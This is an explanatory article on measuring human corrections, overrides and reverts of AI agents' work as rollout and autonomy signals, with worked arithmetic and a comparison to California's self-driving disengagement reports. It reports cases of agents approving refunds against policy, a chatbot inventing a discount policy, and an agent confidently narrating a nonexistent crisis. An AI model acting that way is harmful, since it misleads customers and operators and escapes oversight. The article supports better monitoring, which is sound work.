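# Human correction, edit and override rates as deployment signals for AI agents

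## What are correction rates, and why are they used when rolling out an AI agent?

A correction rate is the share of an AI agent's outputs or actions that people edit, reject, undo, interrupt or take over. Software collects this data during ordinary supervised work, such as when a support worker rewrites a reply the agent drafted or a programmer discards a code change the agent proposed. Companies that run agents use these rates to decide whether to release a new version to more users and whether to let an agent work with less checking.

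Anthropic makes the Claude models and a coding agent called Claude Code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other programs or sending messages to other agents. These tools separate an agent from a chatbot. For example, a chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, while an agent with access to the payment system can pay the refund.

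### How software teams release a new version

In a staged rollout, a team gives a new version of its software to a small share of users, checks how it behaves, and widens the share step by step. The first step is often a canary release, which Google's *Canarying Releases* defines as putting a change into only part of a service, for a limited time, and evaluating how it does there. The traffic that gets the new version is the canary, and the rest is the control. If the new version breaks 20% of the requests it handles and the canary receives 5% of traffic, only 1% of all requests fail (0.20 × 0.05), and the team can go back to the old version before most users notice.

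Real Python's *canary release* gives a typical timetable. The new version gets 5% of traffic at 9:00 a.m., 25% at 9:20, 50% at 9:50 and 100% by 10:30. At each step the team checks the share of requests that end in an error and the latency (how long a reply takes).

Those two numbers suit ordinary web software. Google's worked example is a simple service that returns facts such as the price of a product. Google says a team could measure the service's correctness, but that response codes and latency are probably the best choices because users notice when a request fails or is slow.

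### Failures without an error message

An agent can fail while both numbers look fine. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that serve language models, points out that monitoring software counts a request as a success if it returns the web's standard "OK" code within the time allowed, regardless of the reply's content.

A timeout or a garbled response is an explicit failure, which software can detect. A semantic failure is a well-formed response with incorrect content, such as a polite reply that misstates the policy or code that runs but computes the wrong total. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) reports an experiment with planted semantic faults. Systems with no separate step for verifying answers returned a wrong result without warning between 13.2% and 17.6% of the time.

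*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a failure in a personal-assistant agent. A nightly job gathers material from the assistant's stored notes, but a logging bug put error messages where that material should have been. The language model read them and wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system delivered the analysis as a routine digest, and no test failed.

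In customer support, the same kind of failure costs money. DigitalToday, relaying a CNBC story, quotes an IBM executive on a customer-service agent that approved refunds against company policy even though it had no technical defect. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts how Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after his flight. The airline had no such policy, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. An answer like that does no visible harm until the customer acts on it, which in this case could have been three months later.

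Much the same is true of code. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which others can review before someone merges it into the shared code. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by coding agents and concluded that a successful merge is not a reliable sign of good code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days and found that 4.5% needed a later change to repair problems the pull request had introduced. About half of those repairs came after the first week, so a week-long canary would have missed them. *Canary Release*, a standard description of the method, describes teams finishing their canaries in minutes or hours.

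*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts failures by how they are discovered. An immediate failure sets off an alert within minutes, a delayed one surfaces within hours or days, and a silent one is found only through an audit, a complaint or a manual check, often weeks or months later. Of the 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 53% were silent. The sample is skewed, because incidents reach court files and public postmortems when they have hurt or embarrassed someone, and it doesn't give a failure rate for agents in general. It does suggest that alerts alone miss many failures.

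In Wu's case study, an assistant with 4,286 automated tests still had 22 failures that lasted between 13 hours and 60 days while its indicators showed no problem. People discovered roughly 70% of these failures by reading the output. Wu collected only failures that the automated checks had missed, so the figure can't show that people are better than tests at finding failures overall.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three separate changes. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning because long waits were making the program look frozen. Users said the agent felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. A canary release judged on latency would probably have shown that change as an improvement. Another change, on 26 March, contained a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier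 reasoning, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code review, several layers of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, and it lasted 15 days.

The evidence in that episode came from users, although Anthropic at first had trouble telling their reports apart from ordinary feedback. Counting what people do with each piece of an agent's work is a more systematic way to gather such evidence.

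### From draft to final use

Take a customer who writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order, drafts a reply and prepares a payment of $40. A support worker sees both before anything goes out, and has several options:

- To *accept* is to let the output or action go ahead as proposed. The worker presses send.
- To *edit* is to keep the output but change part of it. The worker corrects the amount to $35.
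- To *reject* is to refuse the output or action, so that it never takes effect. If the worker also puts a different decision in its place, such as a new lamp instead of a refund, the rejection is an override.
- To *take over* is to finish the task in the agent's place. The worker closes the draft and deals with the customer personally.

Once the reply and the money have gone out, the worker can still *undo* the action (reverse it after it has taken effect), for instance by cancelling the payment. After that the reply is in final use, and the customer spends the money or makes plans around the promise. Where a company lets its agent answer customers directly, nobody sees a draft to accept, edit or reject. A person can then only take over when the conversation reaches them, or undo the action later.

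A code change involves more people. A developer asks an agent to fix a bug in how a program calculates due dates. The agent reads files, edits them and runs commands. It may ask permission before each step, and the developer accepts or rejects each request. The developer can also *interrupt* the agent, which means stopping it partway through to redirect it or end the task. When the agent finishes, it opens a pull request. A reviewer can merge it unchanged, edit it by adding their own changes, reject it by closing it, or take over and write the fix from scratch.

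After the merge, the new code goes into the product and customers start to rely on its dates. Anyone who finds a problem, even long after the merge, can restore the earlier code with a revert. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) looked for reverts in the 90 days after each merge. Between 6.1% and 14.5% of the agents' pull requests were reverted, depending on the coding agent, compared with 11.5% of those written by people.

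Each act feeds one or more rates, although teams differ in exactly what they count.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Correction rate | The share of an agent's outputs or actions that people edit, reject, undo, interrupt or take over |
| Acceptance rate | The share of suggestions or proposed actions shown to a person that the person accepts |
| Edit rate | The share of accepted outputs that people change, or the amount they change |
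| Override rate | The share of an agent's decisions that a person replaces with a different decision |
| Handoff rate | The share of conversations or tasks that pass from the agent to a person |
| Persistence | Whether accepted work is still in place, unchanged or nearly so, after a stated time |

For example, a team at Google Cloud built an agent that drafts fixes for errors in technical documentation. Fateh and Liu (2026) explain in *The KPIs that actually matter for production AI agents* that the team sorted the agent's proposed changes by whether people accepted them unchanged, accepted them with edits, or reverted them.

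### The case for counting corrections

Corrections are useful mainly because they arise from real work, where a support worker can spot a bad reply without having predicted it. A test covers only the situations its designer thought of. Wu reviewed 15 of the assistant's failures and found that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them. In 12 cases, nobody had considered checking for that type of problem.

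The counts also take almost no extra effort to collect if people already review the agent's work, because the click that sends a reply or merges a pull request leaves a record. The usual alternatives are to pay experts to grade a sample of outputs or to ask users for ratings, which few give. Fateh and Liu note that an explicit thumbs-down is rare and call the undo or revert "the real signal".

Another advantage is that some of these signals arrive quickly. A worker edits or rejects a draft minutes after the agent writes it, which is soon enough to inform a canary release that lasts an afternoon. Reverts and persistence take weeks to measure.

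The people who judge an agent's work also have a reason to check it properly. The worker who sends a bad reply will have to deal with the angry customer, and the developer who merges bad code may have to repair it. But this holds only as long as somebody feels responsible. At Google Cloud, when a technical writer owned a documentation bug and the agent helped, the writer checked the result quickly. When the agent owned the bug, people were unsure who should check it, and the work took longer despite the automation. Fateh and Liu call this a bystander effect.

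### Two decisions

Correction rates help a team decide whether to ship a new version of an agent by comparing it with the current one. Suppose support staff edit or reject 18 of every 100 drafts from the current version, and 27 of every 100 from a new version that is handling a small share of requests in a canary release. If the staff and the mix of requests are similar for both versions, and there are enough drafts to make chance an unlikely explanation, the team has good reason to stop the rollout.

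The other decision is whether to let the agent act with less supervision. This depends on how good the agent is in absolute terms, since it can be better than its predecessor and still not be fit to work alone. An engineering blog, tianpan.co (2026), suggests reducing supervision when people override fewer than 3% of the agent's decisions (at most 14 in 500) and it makes errors in fewer than 0.5% of the operations that change data, among other conditions. These rates are measured over 500 operations or 30 days, whichever takes longer. The numbers are an illustration, and the blog offers no evidence that 3% is the right threshold. Frequent intervention can also be a reason to give an agent less autonomy. Fateh and Liu read it as a sign that the agent may work better when it acts only on request.

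Anthropic's internal figures show why a falling correction rate can seem like a good reason to give an agent more independence. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The success rate is weaker evidence than it looks because Claude itself judged which sessions succeeded, but the drop in interventions would have meant much less without it.

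### When nobody corrects anything

A missing correction may mean that the work was good, or that nobody read it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a count in which 61.4% of coding agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. Someone may have read some of these without leaving a record, but for the rest, the lack of edits and rejections is no evidence of the code's quality. People who have to approve every step tire of it, which Willison, a software developer and blogger, calls confirmation fatigue. tianpan.co's *AI Co-Pilot vs. AI Pilot* (2026) treats a flat override rate near zero as a warning that no one is watching.

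More corrections can also mean that users are paying closer attention. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code interrupt it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, even though experienced users more often let it run without approving each step. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users have changed how they supervise, and step in when they see something go wrong.

Suppose two support teams have 100 drafts each. One team reads every draft, and finds and fixes two wrong ones. The other reads only ten, and also finds and fixes two. Both record a correction rate of 2%, but if the ten drafts were typical, the second team has sent out about 18 wrong replies.

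## How is each rate counted, and what moves it besides quality?

Both support teams recorded 2% because they divided their corrections by the number of drafts the agent wrote. Dividing by the number of drafts somebody read would leave the first team at 2% but raise the second to 20%, even though the agent's replies would be the same.

Anyone who defines a correction rate has to choose the numerator, the denominator, whether the unit is a single action or a whole task, how long to wait for a correction, and how to treat cases where the person doesn't respond. Two companies can differ on all of these choices and still publish their results under the same name.

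### GitHub Copilot's funnel

In early 2022, GitHub Copilot was a tool that suggested code while a programmer typed. It was much simpler than today's coding agents, but its event log is a good model of careful definition. *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*, which compared that log with programmers' answers to a survey, lists these events among others:

| Event | What the software records |
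|---|---|
| Opportunity | A rule finds that a suggestion might be appropriate at this point, for example because the cursor is not in the middle of a word |
| Shown | A suggestion appears on the screen |
| Accepted | The programmer puts the suggestion into the file |
| Mostly unchanged | The accepted code is still there with limited changes (a Levenshtein distance under 33%, which measures how much of the text differs) after 30, 120, 300 or 600 seconds |
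| Unchanged | The accepted code is still there exactly as suggested after the same intervals |

The events form a funnel, because a programmer can accept only what the software has shown, and only accepted code can persist. Suppose the software finds 1,000 opportunities and shows 500 suggestions. The programmer accepts 135 of them, and 90 are still unchanged after ten minutes. The shown rate is 50% (500 of 1,000), the acceptance rate is 27% (135 of 500) and the persistence rate is 67% (90 of 135). The study also defines "efficiency" as the share of opportunities that lead to an accepted and unchanged suggestion, here 9% (90 of 1,000). The 27% acceptance rate is Copilot's actual figure from the study, and the other figures are invented.

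A coding agent has a similar funnel: the bugs people assign to it, the pull requests it opens, the ones people merge, and the ones still in place a month later. A team can calculate any of these rates afterwards if it logs every stage, but pull requests alone won't show how often the agent gave up on a bug.

### Accepted, edited or ignored

Copilot's acceptance rate includes every suggestion the programmer accepts, no matter how much of it they later rewrite. Fateh and Liu define acceptance rate more strictly, as how often people accept an agent's output without significant edits.

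Suppose a support agent writes 120 drafts in a day. Workers send 60 unchanged, edit and send 25, reject 15, and never open the other 20. The acceptance rate for the 100 opened drafts is 85%, or 60% if only unedited drafts count as accepted. The edit rate is 29% of the 85 drafts sent, or 25% of the 100 opened.

The 20 unopened drafts further widen the range of acceptance rates possible for the same day's work, to between 50% and 88%. If the team counts them as shown but not accepted, acceptance falls to 71% (85 of 120), or 50% on the stricter definition. If the software sends unopened drafts automatically after an hour and logs them as accepted, the rate rises to 88% (105 of 120).

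Silence means different things in different products. A Copilot user who ignores a suggestion and keeps typing has turned it down, and it counts as a rejection in the acceptance rate. When an agent goes ahead unless somebody stops it, silence lets the action through, whether or not anyone looked. Reporting "no response" as a separate category is safer than counting it with acceptances or rejections.

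### Actions and tasks

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions across 20 tasks, and people interrupt it 6 times, in 5 of the tasks. The interruption rate is 3% per action (6 of 200) and 25% per task (5 of 20).

The per-task rate is more useful to a manager who wants to know how many jobs will need a person's attention. The per-action rate is closer to the chance that a given step will need stopping, but it depends on how the agent divides its work. If a new version does the same 20 tasks in 100 larger steps, and people interrupt it the same 6 times, its per-action rate doubles to 6% while its per-task rate stays at 25%. An agent could also halve its per-action rate by splitting each step in two, if the number of interruptions stayed the same.

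Counting actions can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The steps of a task depend on each other, so if an agent misreads the request at the start, a person may have to stop it several times for the same mistake. A team therefore learns less from 200 actions across 20 tasks than from 200 actions across 200 tasks.

Acceptance rates similarly ignore size, giving a one-word suggestion the same weight as a 20-line one. GitHub also logs the number of characters in each accepted suggestion, so it can measure how much code Copilot contributes per hour.

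### How long to wait

The longest window in the Copilot study was 600 seconds. That is long enough to catch a suggestion the programmer deletes after a failed test, but not a bug that a customer finds the next day. The study recorded several intervals because it was unclear how long to wait.

A longer window also picks up more changes that have nothing to do with the quality of the original code. Researchers studying Copilot expected that accepted code would at some point become simply part of the program, so later changes would no longer reflect on Copilot. For example, if a shop extends its refund period and a developer rewrites a correct function to match, the change will lower a 90-day persistence rate as though the original code had been faulty.

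A team comparing two versions of an agent also has to count reverts over the same window for both. Suppose developers reverted 6% of the current version's pull requests within 30 days of merging them, and have reverted 2% of the new version's, which were all merged ten days ago. If two thirds of the current version's reverts came after the tenth day, its ten-day rate was also 2%, so the lower figure doesn't show that the new version is better.

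### Edit distance

Measuring how much of an output people change usually requires some form of edit distance. One form, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Changing "cost" to "costs" takes one insertion, so the distance is 1. To compare texts of different lengths, software divides the distance by text length to get a percentage.

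Edit distance does not measure how much the meaning changed. Suppose a shop gives refunds for 30 days, and its agent drafts the sentence "Refunds within 90 days." A support worker changes the 9 to a 3. The distance is 1 in a sentence of 23 characters, or about 4%, but the edit shortens the promised refund period by 60 days and may save the shop from paying refunds it never meant to offer.

Now suppose the agent correctly writes "Refunds within 30 days." Another worker finds this curt and sends "You have 30 days to get your money back." The first sentence has 23 characters and the second has 40, so the edit takes at least 17 insertions, which is about 43% of the longer sentence and 74% of the shorter one. Under a 33% threshold, the software would log the wrong reply as mostly unchanged and the correct one as heavily edited.

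Levenshtein distance also has no operation for moving text, so if a worker moves an apology from the end of a reply to the beginning, the software may count it as deleted and retyped. In code, changing a single character can determine whether a program includes the last day of a deadline, while renaming a variable can change dozens of lines without affecting what the program does.

Edit distance is better read as a rough measure of labour. Fateh and Liu measure the share of generated text that people keep and count a draft as a success if they keep 80% of it, which is reasonable if the goal is to save typing. *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity* argues that a suggestion that gives the programmer a useful template may be worth as much as a correct but obvious line. A team that wants to know about errors needs to record the reason for each edit, for instance by asking workers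 to mark whether they corrected a fact or only changed the tone.

### What moves a rate when quality stays the same

Even a carefully defined rate varies with who uses the tool and when. GitHub did not change Copilot's model or prompting during the four-week study, but acceptance among US users was 21.2% in working hours, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends. A team that released a new version on a Friday evening and checked the rate on Sunday could mistake the usual weekend rise for an improvement in the product. Junior developers also accepted more suggestions than senior ones, so acceptance can rise just because a rollout reaches less experienced users.

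The mix of tasks can reverse a comparison between two versions of an agent. Suppose workers correct 10% of the current version's drafts on simple requests and 40% on complicated ones. Simple requests make up 80% of its work, so its overall rate is 16% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40%). A new version is better at both, with rates of 8% and 35%, but half of its requests are complicated. Its overall rate is therefore 21.5%, which looks worse. Comparing the versions separately on each kind of request avoids this problem. So does calculating the new version's rate on the old mix, which is 13.4%.

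An agent can also look better by offering less. In the earlier example, the software showed 500 suggestions and the programmer accepted 135. Suppose a stricter filter shows only the 200 most promising, and the programmer accepts 90 of them and leaves 65 of those unchanged. Acceptance rises from 27% to 45% and persistence from 67% to 72%. But the programmer ends up with 65 lasting suggestions instead of 90, and efficiency drops from 9% to 6.5%. A support agent that drafts replies only to easy questions looks better for the same reason.

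A change in default settings can alter the denominator without anyone noticing. Suppose a coding agent asks for permission 100 times, 80 times to read files and 20 times to run commands. The developer approves every file read and refuses 4 of the commands, so the rejection rate is 4%. The company then lets the agent read files without asking by default. The developer now sees only the 20 command requests and still refuses 4, so the rate rises to 20% even though the agent attempts the same actions.

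The effort it takes to reject a suggestion also affects these rates. Fateh and Liu give the example of Smart Compose, which suggests the rest of a sentence in Gmail. A user presses Tab to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to reject it, so rejection takes almost no effort. If a support tool sends a draft with one click but requires a form to reject it, some workers will send mediocre drafts. Others will delete the text, write their own and send that, and the software will log an edit even though the worker rejected the draft.

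Differences like these may explain why IntelliCode Compose, a tool similar to Copilot, had a reported acceptance rate of 10% against Copilot's 27%. *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity* attributes the gap to the kind of suggestion each tool offers or to interface design, and says such differences make it hard to judge a system's value by its acceptance rate.

A canary release removes some of these problems. If the software assigns requests to the two versions at random over the same hours, both should get a similar mix of users and tasks. Random assignment doesn't help with differences that the new version creates, such as offering fewer drafts or asking for permission less often.

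### Self-driving cars in California

California probably has the longest public record of people taking over from an AI system. From 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars to report their "disengagements" every year. The rule, in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered any case where the car left autonomous mode because the technology had failed, or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Companies had to describe the cause, state whether the driver or the technology had started the disengagement, and give the miles each car drove in autonomous mode.

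Dividing the miles by the disengagements gives miles per disengagement, which soon became a kind of ranking of companies. Waymo (2019) announced that its cars had gone 11,017 miles per disengagement in 2018, halving its disengagement rate, and said the reports helped the state understand "how well a self-driving car is doing its job". *Self-Driving Test Miles Zoom In California* (Bigelow, 2019) gives a figure of 5,205 miles for Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors.

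Cruise did almost all of its testing on the streets of San Francisco and told the DMV that it deliberately looked for the hardest situations there, so Waymo's cars weren't necessarily twice as good. A mile among pedestrians and cyclists offers more chances to go wrong than a mile on an empty road, but both count as one mile in the denominator.

The companies also disagreed about what to count. AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter to DMV* describes the extreme case. Between April 2017 and June 2018, Apple's cars drove 24,604 miles in autonomous mode and recorded 76,557 disengagements, or about three per mile. Apple had told its drivers to take over whenever the car met something beyond its proven abilities, such as roadworks, and it counted every instance. From July 2018 it reported only "important" disengagements, meaning those that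 might have led to a safety-related event or a breach of traffic rules. There were 28 of those in 56,135 miles, or one in about 2,005 miles. The reported rate improved more than 6,000-fold. The cars may also have become better over those months, but the reports don't show how much of the change came from that and how much from the new definition.

Other companies made such choices less visibly. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that some manufacturers left out driver takeovers they considered unnecessary. Google, whose project later became Waymo, simulated what would have happened if its drivers had not stepped in. 9to5Google reported that the car would have touched something in 13 of 69 cases, including two involving traffic cones. In the other 56, the driver may have prevented a near miss or just been careful, and a more cautious driver would give the same car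 a higher rate.

The league table also gave companies a reason to drive on easier roads. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief technology officer, complained that the metric was pushing companies to do so in tests and demonstrations, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. He added that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over out of courtesy to other motorists. Waymo, which had once publicized its falling rate, later said that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology, according to Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*. These companies had an interest in playing down an unflattering number, but the Apple and Cruise figures support their complaint.

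Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, use the California reports to argue that data suitable for monitoring may not be suitable for ranking. A fair comparison needs similar exposure (the number of chances for something to go wrong), a similar domain (where and in what conditions the system worked) and the same method of capturing events. The California reports accounted for only part of the exposure, by recording miles. The argument also applies to AI agents, since an agent with more users will have more failures even if it is no less reliable.

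California DMV's announcement of the final set of reports, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), explained that companies also did not have to report disengagements from driving under a deployment permit, which covers the stage after testing. When a company moved its most reliable cars from testing to deployment, their miles could disappear from the record and leave the remaining fleet looking worse. The announcement described the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

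Comparing one company's rates across years is safer if its routes and definitions stay the same. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, pointed out that the robotaxi developer Nuro fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. The drop is a good reason to ask Nuro what happened, but it doesn't establish that the cars became worse, because Nuro could have moved to harder streets or told its drivers to be more cautious.

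California has now abolished disengagement reports. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV accepted the industry's argument that many disengagements happen for routine or discretionary reasons, and concluded that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It described the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, even a routine one, but the rule's text covered only failures and takeovers that safety required. People were still reading the definition in different ways twelve years after reporting began.

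The new rules took effect on 28 April 2026, and monthly reporting began on 26 August, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). When a test driver takes over, the company must report it only if the driver was responding to a system failure, which California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies testing without a driver must report each time a car becomes immobilized. Both groups must also report collisions, miles driven and hard braking. For deployed cars, companies now report miles every quarter, along with either immobilizations or system failures depending on the type of car, which closes part of the old gap.

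None of these figures is a pass mark for the next stage. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company with ordinary passenger cars must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for deployment. It must also submit a structured argument that the vehicle is safe.

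The new takeover count still relies on judgement, because someone at the company has to decide whether the driver was responding to a malfunction or just being careful. The hard-braking count requires less judgement because sensors can measure what qualifies. A company must report any braking that slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. But this can include correct driving, such as braking hard for a child in the road. The California DMV narrowed the definition during drafting partly because it worried that counting harmless or appropriate braking would mislead the public.

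## What can a correction rate say about the true error rate?

A correction happens only when a person notices something and acts on it. The correction rate therefore depends on both how often the agent is wrong and how people respond to its work, and a short formula separates these two factors.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a support agent writes 1,000 drafts, and experts with plenty of time would call 100 of them wrong. The agent's error rate, *e*, is 10%. The workers who review the drafts correct 60 of the wrong ones, so their detection rate, *d*, is 60%. They also correct 45 of the 900 acceptable drafts, perhaps because they misremember a policy, so their false-correction rate, *f*, is 5%.

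| | Corrected | Not corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Acceptable drafts | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All drafts | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

The company's log contains only the bottom row, which gives a correction rate of 10.5%. This is close to the true error rate because the 45 needless corrections happen to roughly offset the 40 errors that went uncorrected.

The correction rate, *I*, is the sum of the two kinds of correction:

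*I = e·d + (1 − e)·f*

Here that is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.105. Escaped errors make up *e·(1 − d)* of all outputs, or 4%.

The detection rate depends on somebody opening the output and then seeing the mistake. The support team that read 10 of its 100 drafts and fixed two had a detection rate of about 10% if those ten were typical. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, work out what a partial check like this establishes by itself. The 90 unread drafts could all be fine or all be wrong, so the total number of errors is between 2 and 92. The team can estimate the total at 20 only if it picked the ten drafts at random.

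### Many error rates fit one correction rate

A log supplies *I* and leaves *e*, *d* and *f* unknown. Even if people never correct acceptable work (*f* = 0), a correction rate of 3% fits very different agents:

| Error rate | Detection rate | Corrections per 1,000 outputs | Escaped errors per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 30 | 0 |
| 6% | 50% | 30 | 30 |
| 20% | 15% | 30 | 170 |

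If reviewers correct only real errors, the true error rate is at least as high as the correction rate. If they also change acceptable work, the correction rate can be higher than the error rate. For example, an agent that made no errors would have a 3% correction rate if reviewers needlessly changed 3% of its outputs.

An agent with an override rate near tianpan.co's 3% threshold could be any of these, so a team would have to check the blog's separate error limit some other way.

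### When corrections fall

Suppose an agent gets 10% of its outputs wrong all year and reviewers never correct acceptable work. In January, reviewers catch half of the errors, so they correct 5% of outputs and miss errors in another 5%. By December they catch only a fifth, so they correct 2% and miss errors in 8%. The correction rate has fallen by more than half, which makes the agent seem to have improved even though its error rate hasn't changed.

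Reviewers have reason to relax over time if the AI keeps doing well. One of the 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Reviewers can reasonably check somewhat less when an agent really has improved. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely to turn up an error than the one before. The best time to stop depends on how likely an error was to begin with. In one worked example, a checker takes five minutes on average to find an existing error, repairing it takes ten minutes, and a missed error wastes ten hours. A checker who knows the AI's error rate and minimizes the total time lost will miss errors in about 0.85% of outputs. That figure stays the same as the AI improves, until the AI's own error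 rate drops below 0.85% and checking is no longer worthwhile.

Under those assumptions, a checker whose agent is wrong 10% of the time spends about 12 minutes on each output and corrects 9.2% of outputs. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, the checker spends about 4 minutes on each and corrects 1.2%. The error rate is five times lower and the correction rate nearly eight times lower, but the share of outputs with uncorrected errors is 0.8% in both cases.

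Suppose the checker believes the error rate has dropped to 2% when it is still 10%. The checker again spends about 4 minutes, corrects 5.8% of outputs and lets errors through in 4.2%. Corrections have fallen by more than a third and escaped errors have risen fivefold, even though the agent hasn't changed.

The constant 0.85% depends on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors, but the prediction that overconfident people check less and miss more does not. Lijo tested this prediction on AI reviewers that checked nine figures in each brief. When told that the drafting model's error rate was a tenth of its true value, a reviewer checked seven fewer figures and missed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment doesn't show how strongly people would react to the same false information.

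### Comparing two versions

The formula also explains why a canary release can be informative even when nobody knows *d* or *f*. If both are the same for the old and new versions, then:

*I(new) − I(old) = (e(new) − e(old)) × (d − f)*

As long as people correct wrong outputs more often than acceptable ones, the version with more corrections has more errors. The gap in corrections understates the gap in errors. In the earlier canary, staff corrected 18 of 100 drafts from the current version and 27 of 100 from the new one. With a detection rate of 60% and a false-correction rate of 5%, the error rates would be about 24% and 40%, so the 9-point gap in corrections would reflect a 16-point gap in errors.

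But even random assignment can't make the two versions' mistakes equally easy to see. Suppose a new version is wrong 15% of the time instead of 10%, but writes so convincingly that reviewers catch 30% of its errors instead of 60%. If reviewers make no false corrections, the correction rate falls from 6% to 4.5%, while the rate of uncaught errors rises from 4% to 10.5%.

In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent. They readily found defects that made a check fail, but often missed defects that passed the available checks, while remaining confident. A new version of an agent that fixes only the first kind of defect could therefore lower the detection rate even if the reviewers don't change.

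### Solving for the error rate

A team that knows *d* and *f* can work backwards. The formula for *I* is the same as *I = f + e·(d − f)*, so subtracting *f* and dividing gives:

*e = (I − f) / (d − f)*

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave this adjustment. In medical terms, *d* is the test's sensitivity and *1 − f* is its specificity.

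*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the rapid test detected 94.1% of infections and wrongly flagged 3.1% of uninfected people. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, less than half the raw figure, because even a low false positive rate produces a large share of the positive results when most people are uninfected.

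Researchers now use the same correction for AI systems. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it when one AI model grades another's answers. *SALUS* (2026) uses it to estimate the share of tasks in a set of database questions that have faulty answer keys. It used an automated auditor to flag suspect tasks across the whole set, then measured how often the auditor was right on a random sample of 200 tasks that people had labelled. For BIRD, one widely used set, the corrected estimate was about 39%.

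For an agent with a correction rate of 3%, a detection rate of 15% and a false-correction rate of 1%, the estimated true error rate is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.15 − 0.01), or about 14%. That means about 143 errors in 1,000 outputs. Reviewers catch 21 of them and miss the other 122. They also needlessly change 9 acceptable outputs, which brings the total to 30 corrections.

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives two formulas that apply here. The share of corrections that fix a real error is *e·d / I*, or about 71%. The share of uncorrected outputs that are acceptable is *(1 − f)·(1 − e) / (1 − I)*, or about 87%. About one in eight uncorrected outputs is therefore wrong, although people corrected only 3% of the agent's work.

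A team that can only guess at *d* and *f* can still try a range of plausible values, as Edwards and colleagues suggest. For a correction rate of 3%, the estimated error rates are:

| | *f* = 0% | *f* = 1% | *f* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 15% | 20% | 14% | 8% |
| *d* = 50% | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| *d* = 90% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

Changing *f*, the rate of needless edits to acceptable outputs, by one percentage point can halve the estimated true error rate. This is because most outputs are acceptable, so even a low *f* produces many corrections.

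### When the estimate fails

**The estimate is unreliable when people correct good and bad work almost equally often.** If *d* equals *f*, the correction rate is the same whatever the error rate, and the formula divides by zero. If they are close, small errors in *d*, *f* or the correction rate cause large errors in the estimate. With 1,000 outputs in the example above, chance alone leaves a 95% range of about 7% to 22% around the 14% estimate, even if *d* and *f* are exactly right. If the team measured *d* and *f* on only 100 wrong and 100 acceptable outputs, the range widens to between zero and about 30%, using the variance formula from Edwards and colleagues.

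If an expert graded 200 randomly chosen outputs directly, the estimated range for the true error rate would be about 9% to 19%, provided the expert catches what ordinary reviewers miss. Choi and colleagues compared the same two approaches for AI judges, pairing eight models as judges and subjects on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Even under favourable assumptions, only 6 of the 56 pairings needed fewer human labels to measure the judge's error rates than to check answers directly.

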